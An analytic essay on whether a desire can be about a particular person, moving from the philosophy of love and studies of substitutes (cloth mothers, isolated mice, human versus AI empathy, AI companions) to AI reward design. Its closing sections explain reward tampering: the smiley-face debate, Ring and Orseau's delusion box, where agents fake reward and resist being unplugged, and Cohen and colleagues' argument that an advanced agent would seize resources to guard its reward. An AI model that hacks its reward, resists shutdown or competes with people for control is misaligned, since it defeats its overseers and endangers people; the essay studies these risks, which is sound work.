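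The philosopher Ingmar Persson argues, in a passage Grau quotes, that a person can cause love only by having certain features, so what one loves is really those features as they occur in that person. Grau answers that this confuses the basis of love with its object. Similarly, the word "water" got its meaning from something clear and drinkable, but it refers to that substance, not to anything clear and drinkable.

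Amélie Rorty made a different objection to Kraut. She suspected that people who ask to be loved for themselves, and not for their yellow hair, are only afraid that the love will end. Grau replies with the example of a man who has a month to live. He has no hope that the love will last, but he may still want to know whether his lover loves him or just his blue eyes and his skill at croquet. Love for an individual also doesn't have to survive everything. Kraut wrote that "every love has its limits", and a woman who stops loving a man when he turns cruel may still have loved more than his kindness.

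Wong's *A Temporal Relationship Theory for the Justification of Love* describes a remaining puzzle, which is that love seems to have reasons yet can outlast them. Niko Kolodny answers in "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003) that the reason for loving someone is mainly one's relationship with them. On this view, a man loves his sister because she is his sister and they grew up together. A wittier woman can't take her place because she doesn't share that history with him, and the history remains even if his sister loses her wit.

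Kolodny's view explains loyalty well, but it is less able to explain love that comes before any relationship, such as love for someone who barely knows one exists. Grau doubts that valuing a relationship can justify everything Kolodny says it does. Valuing only the relationship would also be a poor goal for Anna's robot, because it would give the robot a reason to stop her from moving in with someone who made her happier. Kolodny avoids this problem by holding that loving someone also involves valuing that person.

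### The perfect duplicate

Someone who refuses to accept a similar person in place of their beloved might do so only because the two differ in their memories and habits. To rule this out, philosophers imagine an exact duplicate, who has the same memories and habits as the beloved.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines that he loves Mary Smith, who uses a machine that destroys her body and makes an exact copy of it. The copy, whom he calls her Replica, has Mary's character and seems to remember everything they did together. Parfit claims that he would love the Replica and that he ought to. He means that the best kind of love would continue, not that he has a moral duty to love her.

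Parfit's case is stronger than it may first appear. The Replica knows the old jokes, wants to carry on with their plans, and would be heartbroken if he turned her away, and nothing about her thoughts or feelings gives him a reason to. She isn't made of the same matter as Mary, but ordinary bodies replace much of their matter too. If a lover objects that she just isn't Mary, Parfit asks why that should matter. He argues that being the same person over time consists only in physical and psychological connections, and that the psychological ones are what matters, whatever causes them. A lover who refuses the Replica has to care about something beyond Mary's whole mental life and an exactly similar body.

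Grau thinks people may care about exactly that, and he offers no deeper reason because he thinks none is needed. He borrows a comparison from Kenneth Henley, who asks why it matters to you that you go on living and flourish, and not just that someone like you does. "Because I am I" doesn't explain it, yet few people conclude that their concern for themselves is a mistake. In Grau's view, attachment to a particular person is similarly basic, and other reasons depend on it.

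This is a reason to think that refusing the duplicate isn't irrational. It doesn't show that someone who accepts her is making a mistake or never loved Mary. Appealing to history also doesn't settle another of Parfit's cases, in which one person divides into two, because both resulting people share the whole of the earlier history.

Whether the original is still alive matters a good deal. If the machine malfunctions and leaves Mary alive in the next room, Parfit's argument may give her lover a reason to love the Replica too, but it gives him no reason to stop caring what happens to Mary. The makers of Anna's robot should worry most about this case, because a robot that moved its concern to a copy of Anna and then treated the original as expendable would have failed Anna even if Parfit is right.

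### Capgras delusion

People with Capgras delusion believe that someone close to them, often a spouse or parent, has been replaced by an impostor who looks the same. Joseph Capgras and Jean Reboul-Lachaux described the condition in 1923. In a case that William Hirstein and V. S. Ramachandran published in 1997, a man with a head injury said that his parents were impostors when he saw them, but was much more willing to accept them as his parents when they spoke to him on the telephone. He denied that the woman in front of him was his mother, even though he could see that she looked exactly like her.

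A common explanation of Capgras delusion is that recognising a face and feeling that it is familiar depend on partly separate processes in the brain. Most people's skin conducts electricity slightly better when they see a face they know, because they sweat a little more. Hadyn Ellis, Andrew Young and colleagues (1997) tested five people with the delusion and did not find the usual difference in skin response between familiar and unfamiliar faces. Conversely, some people who can't recognise faces after brain damage still show a stronger skin response to faces they used to know.

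A missing response to familiar faces can't be the whole cause of Capgras delusion. Daniel Tranel, Hanna Damasio and Antonio Damasio (1995) studied patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, who recognised familiar faces without the usual skin response but did not have the delusion. Many researchers therefore think the delusion also requires a second fault, in how the person evaluates a strange idea.

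The man may still love his mother despite the delusion, and may be desperate to know where she is. His desire is still about her, but he is wrong about which woman would satisfy it. The warm sense of knowing someone is another cue to who they are, and it can be missing even when the right person is in the room. Conversely, a robot could identify Anna correctly every time even if its value function gave her no special weight.

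### Tests for a desire that refers to a person

The makers of Anna's robot could look for four signs that its desire is about her, and some designers have proposed rewards that might produce those signs. A man who wanted revenge on Anna would also show all four, so they don't indicate whether a desire is kind.

- **The desire survives her absence.** While Anna is in hospital, the robot still does things for her that will never earn it a smile. Missing her isn't enough, since a robot that wanted smiles would miss those. This test is not very controversial. Smith finds it plausible that lovers go on wanting a shared life even when circumstances make it impossible, as they did for the medieval lovers Heloise and Abelard.
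- **It discounts known fakes.** The tablet loses its appeal once the robot's world model represents it as a recording. Parfit's argument is no objection here, because a recording has none of Anna's mental life. But a robot that wanted only real smiles from the living Anna would pass this test too.
- **It seeks correction when mistaken.** The robot checks whether the woman at the door is Anna, and whether her smile is sincere, even if the answer may cost it reward. Smith reports Harry Frankfurt's view that love moves people to make a real effort to learn what the beloved cares about. How far this goes is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Troy Jollimore thinks that love tends to "silence" unflattering interpretations of the beloved, though the lover can still recognise them intellectually.
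- **It does not transfer to a duplicate.** This is the most disputed test. Kraut, Grau and Frankfurt accept it, while Parfit and Persson reject it. A weaker version asks only that the desire not move to someone who is merely similar, and Parfit agreed with that much: he thought that even Mary's identical twin could not simply take her place.

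## How far substitutes satisfy people and animals

Many animals are in roughly the same position as Anna's robot. They start life with rules that reward simple signs of company. Researchers have offered such animals boxes, cloth and stuffed birds in place of company, and have offered people chatbots. These studies provide a good deal of evidence about which substitutes work and how well.

### Boots, boxes and cloth mothers

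A newly hatched gosling tends to follow the first large moving thing it sees, and soon prefers it to anything else. Biologists call this imprinting. In the 1930s the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz let greylag goslings hatch in front of him, and they followed him instead of a goose. In laboratories, chicks and ducklings have imprinted on moving boxes, balls and flashing lights.

The rule works in the wild because the first large moving thing near a nest is nearly always the mother. Chicks also respond to more than movement. In the 1980s Mark Johnson, Gabriel Horn and colleagues found that chicks with no experience of either a stuffed hen or a red box tended to approach the hen. The head and neck seemed to attract them, since a jumbled-up specimen worked about as well if it still had those. A stuffed bird can therefore satisfy even this more selective preference.

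Imprinting is an inborn rule that responds to a cue, but it can also attach an animal to one particular thing, which a smile detector can't do alone. A gosling that has imprinted on a boot will pass a real goose to follow the boot, even though the goose fits the description "mother" far better. There is no sign that the gosling wanted a mother and mistook the boot for one. It would presumably accept a second boot that looked the same, though.

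The American psychologist Harry Harlow took infant rhesus monkeys from their mothers and gave them two dummies, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. "The Nature of Love" (1958) reported that the infants spent most of the day clinging to the cloth dummy, even when only the wire one gave milk. When a mechanical toy frightened them, they ran to the cloth dummy. This was evidence against the view, common at the time, that infants become attached to their mothers only because their mothers feed them.

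The cloth dummy satisfied the infant monkeys' wish to cling, but it did not meet all their needs. Monkeys that grew up without live companions often could not play or mate normally, and some of the females later neglected or attacked their own young. An animal can accept a substitute that leaves it badly off, so its acceptance is weak evidence that the substitute meets its needs.

### What satisfies an isolated mouse

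In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested whether the need for company, like hunger, grows when it goes unmet and subsides when it is satisfied. They separated adult female mice of six strains from the sisters they lived with, kept each mouse alone for up to five days, and measured how much the mice interacted during a ten-minute reunion. All six strains sought extra contact after isolation, and the effect grew with the time spent alone. It was strongest in the FVB strain, in which an hour together satisfied the need built up over five days alone.

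The researchers then recorded from nerve cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that also controls hunger and thirst. Some, the isolation cells, were active while a mouse was alone and went quiet when it had company. Others, the reunion cells, did the reverse. When the researchers used light to switch on the isolation cells in mice that had always had company, the mice still sought contact, and they avoided the chamber where the light came on. Switching on the reunion cells in isolated mice reduced their appetite for contact, and mice preferred the chamber where this happened. Switching on the reunion cells is the nearest thing in the study to overwriting the robot's register, because it makes an isolated mouse behave as though it has had company, without a companion or a cue. However, the experimenters controlled the light, so the mice never had to discover it for themselves.

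To test which sense mice use to detect company, researchers separated FVB sisters with a perforated divider for three days. The mice could hear and smell each other but could not touch, and afterwards they sought about as much extra contact as mice that had been entirely alone. Mice given a drug that dulls several kinds of touch nerve took longer to satisfy their need for company when reunited.

Inspired by Harlow's monkey experiments, the team then gave FVB mice a choice between a tunnel lined with soft cloth and a bare one. Mice that had spent a day alone preferred the cloth tunnel, but mice living in a group did not. Isolated mice sought less contact after thirty trips through the cloth tunnel, but not after thirty trips through the bare one. While the mice passed through the cloth tunnel, more than 90% of the recorded isolation cells became less active, and roughly 35% of the reunion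 cells became more active.

So three days within earshot of real sisters did little to meet the mice's social need, while a strip of cloth partly met it. For this part of a mouse's social life, the cue apparently matters more than the companion. However, the groups were small, with seven mice in the divider test and twelve in the tunnel test, and a second strain, C57, showed no preference for cloth. Nobody offered the mice a choice between the cloth and a sister. Isolated mice were also less drawn to strangers than usual, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that isolation drives a mouse back towards its own group. A general craving for soft fur would not obviously explain this.

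### The same words from a person or a program

A letter can comfort someone who is alone, while the physical contact on a packed train usually doesn't, so human loneliness must depend on more than touch. Byrnes has proposed a brain circuit in which human social rewards depend partly on what a person is thinking about someone else. If beliefs about the sender matter, changing only those beliefs should change how satisfying a message is.

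Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) report nine studies with 6,282 participants in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. In the basic design, people described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply. Half believed another participant was writing it and half believed an AI was, but an AI wrote all the replies. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them, and they reported more positive feelings and fewer negative ones.

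Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, reports that the difference in rated empathy in the opening study, which had about 725 participants, was d = 0.34. Cohen's d is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.34 means that a randomly chosen rating from the "human" group would be higher than one from the "AI" group about six times in ten, compared with five by chance. For a measure of shared warmth and trust, the effect was d = 0.43. Zhao repeated the study with a different AI model and 272 participants, and found effects of 0.47 for empathy and 0.37 for warmth and trust. The effect is dependable but moderate, and replies labeled as AI still received high ratings.

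Labelling a reply as human or AI matters more for some kinds of reply than for others. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* describes a study in which researchers asked the AI to emphasise understanding, shared feeling or concern. People rated replies that mainly showed understanding almost the same under either label, but they rated replies that expressed shared feeling or concern higher under the human label. This makes sense if people think a program can work out why they are sad but can't be sad with them.

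General mistrust of AI could explain part of the effect. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people judged medical advice labeled as coming from a human, an AI or both. They rated "human" advice as more empathic than "AI" advice (d = 0.27), but also as more reliable (d = 0.28), which has little to do with being cared for. However, general mistrust should also lower the ratings of replies that only show understanding, and those ratings hardly fell in Rubin's study.

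Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, varied the actual author of a reply and its labeled author separately. People who described a difficult situation felt more heard when an AI had actually written the reply, but less heard when they believed an AI had written it. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects cancelled out when the labels were accurate, and people felt equally heard by AI and human replies.

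In ordinary life, people usually know whether they are talking to a human or an AI and can choose between them. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine a series of events, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each event, participants drew a reply from one of two truthfully labeled decks, "HUMAN" or "AI". Across three studies with 152, 196 and 195 participants, they chose the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies higher, by nearly a point on a seven-point scale in the first two studies and by about a fifth of a point in the third, which used human replies selected for quality, some written by trained crisis responders.

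These participants were therefore willing to accept somewhat worse replies to hear from a person, although 57% is only a mild preference when chance would give 50%. Choosing a person also took them no extra time. Rubin's team added a delay by letting people choose between an immediate AI reply and a later human one. Nautilus reports that 40% were willing to wait up to two years, and that the other 60% preferred to hear from the chatbot straight away. Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* gives the wait as days or weeks. Saying that one would wait two years is much easier than waiting, so the length of the wait is weak evidence.

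The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that some participants chose to wait just so that a person would read about their experience, even though no reply would come. Those participants wanted something to happen in another person's mind. A desire for comforting words can't explain their choice, because they would receive none.

But someone who wants a stranger to understand him may not care how the stranger's life is going. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that people value empathy because it leads them to expect closeness and commitment later, and that this signal weakens when empathy takes little effort or is automated. On that account, the label matters because of what people expect real empathy to bring them.

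*Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* examines the opposite direction, a reader's empathy for someone in a story. Participants read stories written by people or ChatGPT and rated how much they empathised. When the stories came from a ready-made collection, participants empathised more with the human ones even without knowing the author (d = 0.24), and the gap was wider when they knew (d = 0.60). When ChatGPT wrote a new story modelled on the reader's own, readers who did not know the author empathised more with ChatGPT's version (d = 0.47), but this advantage disappeared among readers who knew. Readers' empathy seems to depend on both how well a story fits them and whether anyone lived through it.

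All of these effects depend on what people believe about the source, and those beliefs may be false. The participants in Rubin's studies who felt comforted by what they thought was a fellow human were reading the output of a language model. Like the deceived businessman, they felt satisfied without getting what they wanted. Sensitivity to the source protects people from substitutes they recognise, but it also gives sellers a reason to hide that their products are substitutes.

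### Substitutes that work anyway

People who know they are talking to a program often feel better afterwards. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with the same AI but had been led to think it was human. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

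| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chat with an AI believed to be human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chat with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Chatting with the AI reduced loneliness by about 7 points, as did chatting with a person. This is weak evidence that a companion known to be artificial is as good as a human one. The groups were small after the researchers excluded about half of the original 601 participants, mostly for failing a question about the procedure. The human partner was also a stranger from the same online labour market, whom participants had no reason to miss. Loneliness fell more, by about 10 points, among people who chatted with an AI disguised as a human, but the researchers analysed only the 37% who believed the disguise.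 That group was no longer a random sample, so its larger drop doesn't isolate the value of believing in a human partner.

A longer experiment by the same team has a better control group. For a week, 314 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it (d = 0.20), and on most days it was lower after a chat than in the control group. The control group also became less lonely over the week, perhaps because the daily questions felt like attention. The study is therefore good evidence that a chat relieves loneliness that day, but weaker evidence that the relief lasts.

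Human partners may have an advantage over longer periods. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which texting daily with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI. But the human pairs had met briefly face to face beforehand, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Talking may help no matter who is listening. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* mentions an experiment in which disclosing feelings for 25 minutes benefited people emotionally whether they believed their partner was a person or a program.

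Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, ranging from about one minute for the lightest user to nearly 28 for the heaviest. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely and also spent slightly less time with other people. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could have caused both changes.

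Those who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Heavy use may not have caused this, because participants decided for themselves how long to talk. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose month went badly might still have talked more because they were lonely. Participants were randomly assigned a mode and topic, so conclusions about those are firmer. After allowing for time spent, people in the voice groups were a little less lonely than those in the text group, and people assigned personal topics were a little lonelier than those who chose their own.

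A person can enjoy an AI companion without mistaking it for a friend. Someone living abroad may feel better after looking at photographs of his family every evening and still book a flight home to see them. Loneliness scores can show that a substitute made people feel less lonely. To find out whether it also removed their desire for a real person's company, researchers would need to observe what they give up to be with other people.

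### Helping when leaving is easy

Even a strong preference for human comfort could be selfish, because comfort benefits the person who receives it. The psychologist Daniel Batson spent much of his career on experiments on helping. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), an essay published by the National Humanities Center, he asks whether people ever care about others for the others' sake. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that they do when they feel empathic concern, an emotion such as sympathy directed at someone in need.

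People might help someone who is suffering because they care about that person, or only because watching is unpleasant and they want to end their own distress. Leaving would also end that distress, so if the second explanation is right, most people should leave when leaving is easy. In "Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?" (1981), Batson and colleagues used this prediction to test the two explanations.

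Forty-four psychology students, all women, watched what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at intervals while she did a memory task. Elaine was visibly suffering, and after the second of ten planned rounds she explained that a childhood accident with an electric fence had left her especially sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

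For half the participants, refusing meant that they could go, because they had only agreed to watch two rounds. The others would have to watch the remaining rounds. The researchers also varied empathy by showing each participant a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests either resembled her own or didn't. With 11 women in each of the four conditions, these were the percentages who offered to take the shocks:

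| | Low empathy (Elaine seemed different) | High empathy (Elaine seemed similar) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving was easy | 18% | 91% |
| Leaving was hard | 64% | 82% |

As the distress explanation predicts, most of the low-empathy women helped if they would otherwise have to keep watching, and most left if they could. Most of the high-empathy women helped even when they could have left.

Similarity might affect more than empathy, so a second experiment kept Elaine the same and gave everyone a dummy pill. Some participants believed the pill would cause uneasiness, so they blamed it for their discomfort and took their other feelings to be concern for Elaine. The others believed it would cause warmth and sensitivity, so they took their feelings about Elaine to be mainly distress. When leaving was easy, 83% of the first group helped, compared with 33% of the second. When leaving was hard, the order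 reversed, to 58% and 75%, though with 12 people per condition that difference is only two people. *Empathy altruism* describes a follow-up with a different victim, Carol, who would either study at home or return in a wheelchair to the participant's class. Again, the prospect of seeing her had a large effect on helping among people with low empathy and little effect among people with high empathy.

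A woman who felt for Elaine might have chosen to take a few shocks because she expected to worry about her all evening if she left. Eric Stocks, David Lishner and Stephanie Decker tested this possibility in "Altruism or Psychological Escape" (2009) by leading some participants to believe that they would soon forget the person in need. Those with high empathy still tended to help. This resembles Nozick's machine on a small scale, since the participants expected to lose the troubling thought and acted for the other person anyway.

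Critics proposed other selfish motives that could lead people to help even when they could easily leave. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1987) suggested that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up, an explanation known as negative-state relief. They found that people who believed a pill had temporarily frozen their mood were less inclined to help. Batson's group replied with experiments in which participants expected something else to lift their mood soon. If Cialdini's explanation were right, this expectation should have made helping unnecessary, but it did not reduce helping among those with high empathy.

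*Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports three experiments testing whether people help because they look forward to sharing the victim's happiness. None produced the pattern that this empathic-joy explanation predicts. The explanation is especially close to the case of a robot that works for smiles. In the first experiment, some potential helpers learned that they would hear how a young woman in need was getting on, and others learned that they would not. If people with high empathy help for the joy of good news, they should lose interest in helping when no news will come. In the other two experiments, participants could ask for an update on a needy person after learning that the chance of improvement was 20%, 50% or 80%. People who want joy should ask more often when good news is more likely.

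A more radical proposal is that empathy blurs the boundary between oneself and the other person, so that helping her is in a sense helping oneself. Some studies found that a feeling of oneness predicted people's willingness to help, and that empathy added little once the researchers accounted for oneness. But many of those participants only imagined how they would help a friend or relative. When Batson and colleagues (1997) gave people a chance to help a stranger, empathy increased helping, and this blurring did not seem to explain the increase. Calling such help "selfish" also stretches the word, since a woman who takes Elaine's shocks because she feels at one with her still knows which of them will be shocked.

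Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, called the test results to date "impressive support" for the empathy-altruism hypothesis. The tests support it by ruling out selfish explanations one at a time, so someone can always suggest another. But any new explanation must account for why people help when they can leave, when they expect to feel better soon anyway, and when they will never hear what happened. A single selfish motive that explained all three would be hard to distinguish in practice from caring about the victim.

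The participants thought they were watching a live broadcast of Elaine, but it was a videotape of a woman acting. In one condition, ten of eleven women volunteered to take electric shocks in her place. They did so because the tape made them believe a woman was in trouble, and presumably none of them would have offered to take the place of someone they knew was on an old tape. Their response is therefore less like that of a robot with a tablet than it first appears.

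The tape also shows that what triggers a desire may reveal little about what the desire is for. The women wanted Elaine's shocks to stop, but nothing they did could achieve that because she wasn't receiving any. A participant who learned the truth would probably have felt relieved for the actress and annoyed with the experimenter. She would have had no reason to ask for another tape. A good enough recording could fool a robot that cared about Anna in the same way.

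Feelings depend less on belief than decisions about shocks do. People cry at films while knowing that nobody on the screen has died, but they don't call for help. Human social feelings evidently respond to cues even when the person recognises the fake, while willingness to make sacrifices to help depends much more on what the person believes.

### Would natural selection favour direct concern?

If experiments can't exclude every hidden selfish motive, evolutionary theory might at least show that such a motive is unlikely. Sober, who had criticised Butler's argument from the stone, made this case with the biologist David Sloan Wilson in *Unto Others* (1998). They asked what kind of motive natural selection would be likely to give a parent whose offspring need help. A parent that ultimately wanted only its own pleasure and freedom from pain would have to go through these steps:

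child in trouble → parent believes this → parent feels bad → parent expects helping to relieve the feeling → parent helps

A parent that wanted its child to be well for the child's sake could help as soon as it believed the child was in trouble. A hedonistic parent would help only to make itself feel better, which adds steps that can fail. It may notice the trouble but not feel bad enough to act, or it may find an easier way to feel better, such as putting in earplugs when the baby cries.

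Sober and Wilson compared the two designs with two ways for a simple organism to find oxygen. It could detect oxygen directly, or it could detect its height in the water, since there is usually more oxygen near the surface. Other things being equal, the direct detector is more reliable. Their argument favours a parent moved both by concern for the child and by pleasure and pain over a purely hedonistic one, because each motive is a backup if the other fails.

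Stephen Stich, a philosopher of cognitive science, replied in "Evolution, Altruism and Cognitive Architecture" (2007) that the hedonist's extra links need not be fragile. The argument assumes that bad luck or clever reasoning could make a parent stop believing that helping will make it feel better. But human minds may contain beliefs that develop early and resist contrary evidence. If natural selection gave parents such a "sticky" belief that they will suffer unless they help their child, a hedonist parent would be as dependable as an altruistic one. The belief would be false in a house with earplugs, but natural selection can favour a false belief if it leads to useful behaviour.

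Stich's reply shows that reliability can't decide the matter without facts about how beliefs and desires work in the brain, but it doesn't make hedonism likely. Both designs also depend on the parent's belief about which child is its own. Reed warblers will feed a cuckoo chick several times their own size, and they would make that mistake whether they wanted to help their young or only to quiet an urge.

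The symbol grounding problem is a difficulty for both sides. Sober and Wilson thought natural selection could easily have produced a direct desire for a child's welfare, since even a hedonist parent needs thoughts about how its child is doing. But if Turner is right that genes cannot specify in advance where such a learned thought will form, some mechanism must still connect the desire to the thought. Stich's sticky belief needs a similar mechanism, since it also has to be about the child.

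## What an agent rewarded for smiles comes to want

Anna's robot resembles one that Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, seriously proposed in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He argued that laws like Isaac Asimov's rules for robots would not keep a very intelligent machine safe, because laws are ambiguous and the machine could look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead, above all a love of every human being. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the trained recogniser into a more capable machine as its reward function, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine had been doing and unhappiness discouraged it.

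Hibbard anticipated some of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness might benefit from the deaths of unhappy people, so he modelled his on a mother who attends most to the child who needs her. He also recognised that wanting to be with someone is part of loving them, but that a machine with that wish might impose itself on people who would rather be alone. He suggested rewarding the machine when people want to be with it, so that it would try to attract company without forcing it.

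### Tiny smiley faces

Yudkowsky objected that a happiness drug or vast numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy this reward. He added that the design would seem to work as long as the machine was too weak to replace people. In a book chapter he drafted in 2006, he replaced the mannequins with molecular pictures of smiley faces and asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with them.

In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard objected that the example was absurd because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one. He argued that by the time anyone could build such a machine, its recogniser would read faces better than any person.

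Yudkowsky replied by email that the machine could easily tell a human smile from a molecular smiley face, since any two different images are different strings of ones and zeros. What matters is whether the machine counts both as smiles, and the images alone don't determine that. *Magical Categories* gives an example of how many ways there are to classify images. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, and 2 to the power of that number of ways to sort them into "smile" and "not a smile". A few thousand labelled photographs rule out most of these, but an enormous number remain, including some that count molecular smiley faces as smiles. Which one the machine learns depends on how it generalises.

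Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story that he could not trace to a source and that may be a legend. Army researchers trained a network to detect camouflaged tanks. It did well on photographs they had held back from training, but failed in the Pentagon's own tests. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to detect clouds. He argued that a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way if trained on the same photographs.

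Hibbard had already revised his design by then. In a June 2006 email, he pointed to a 2004 paper in which the recogniser never stops learning. One process learns to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when people agree with its judgments. Another learns how to behave, and is rewarded when the recogniser detects happiness. In his last reply, Hibbard added that people agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human being, and that a sufficiently intelligent learner rewarded for agreeing with people would agree. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the designs. He argued that tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" could replace human agreement, just as tiny faces could replace smiles.

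Hibbard was right about the machine's world model. A capable machine would know that smiley faces aren't people and that its makers would call them fakes. But this knowledge doesn't change the reward if the recogniser is separate software that engineers trained earlier and then froze. Yudkowsky made a related point when he wrote that nobody gives the AI its code to look over and hand back if the code does the wrong thing. Hibbard's revised recogniser can at least improve, but it still learns from signs of agreement, which can be faked.

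Yudkowsky also argued that a superintelligence that wanted smiles could wire a human face into a permanent smile and start copying it, even if it knew exactly what people count as a smile.

Hibbard gave a better reply in a 2003 message to a mailing list. He wrote that babies first love their mothers because of simple rewards such as warmth, milk and smiles, and that these simple values become connected to a rich set of values about the mother as babies learn more about the world. The sound of happiness in his wife's voice still moved him, but he had never considered drugging her or replacing her with "a doll and a tape recording". A reward function that responds only to cues might therefore produce a value function that is about a person. Yudkowsky assumed that the machine would pursue whatever set off its reward. They disagreed about what a rewarded agent learns to want, and a better smile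 detector can't settle that.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out what happens if an agent does want whatever it receives from its senses. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. Everything the world sends passes through the box, which applies a function d before the agent receives it:

what the agent observes = d(what the world sends)

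At first d changes nothing, but the agent can rewrite d whenever it acts, so it can make itself observe anything. For Anna's robot, the box would be a tablet that fits over the camera and plays whatever the robot chooses.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The reward signal, which is part of what it observes | Sets the reward to 1 and leaves the rest of the picture alone |
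| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by what it observes, as soon as possible | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct guesses about its next observation | Shows itself something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it finds out about its environment | Avoids using it constantly, because its own inventions teach it nothing |

The argument about the reinforcement learner takes only a few lines. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the existence of a working box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from ordinary life. Using the box is worth at least P, since it pays 1 if it works. Suppose, generously, that ordinary life would pay a perfect 1 if there were no box. Leaving the box alone is then worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

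P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If Anna's company gives the robot an average reward of 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 71%. The threshold rises with the average reward, so at 0.95 the robot would need to be about 95% sure.

The knowledge-seeking agent is the only one of the four that stays interested in the world. Such a robot would be bored by a recording it had chosen itself, and would go back to Anna because she is surprising. That isn't the same as caring about her, since the robot might insult her just to see how she reacted.

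The result rests on several assumptions:

- The agents are ideal planners modelled on AIXI, a mathematical agent that weighs up every computable environment it might be in. No real computer could run one.
- They have already explored enough to be confident that the box exists.
- The box is always available and does exactly what the agent tells it to.
- Nothing can harm the agent while it uses the box.
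- What the agent wants is fixed from the start as a function of what it observes.

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau drop the assumption about harm and let the environment rewrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the ideal reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. It can protect its code because it has faked only the reward and still observes everything else. A robot that gets its reward from its tablet could therefore still try to stop anyone who might unplug it.

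Ring and Orseau's conclusion depends mostly on their assumption about what the agent wants. Their reinforcement learner wants reward by definition, so the paper can't show that training would produce such an agent. Hibbard later called the box a precise analogy to the rats with electrodes in their brains, and in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) he recommended agents whose goals concern their model of the world.

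### Why an advanced agent would test the signal

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne gave a different argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Their agent doesn't know at first what its reward depends on and has to find out.

In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain the idea with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. The agent could explain its past rewards as either the number on the box or the number the camera saw, since both fit everything that has happened. To find out which is right, it can put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward matches the number on the paper, so it rejects the box explanation and tries to maximise the number the camera sees.

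The paper's labels for the two explanations are short for "distal" (the box) and "proximal" (the camera), as in the distality problem. For Anna's robot, the tablet would serve the same purpose as the piece of paper.

The paper goes on to argue that such an agent would be catastrophic. However safe the camera is, more energy could always make it a little safer from asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans, so the agent would compete with people for all the energy there is. The whole argument depends on six assumptions, which in plain terms are these:

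1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about its surroundings, including where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and understands when information is worth what it costs.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the distal explanation.
4. The test costs little whichever explanation is true.
5. An agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
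6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest that it is possible to win.

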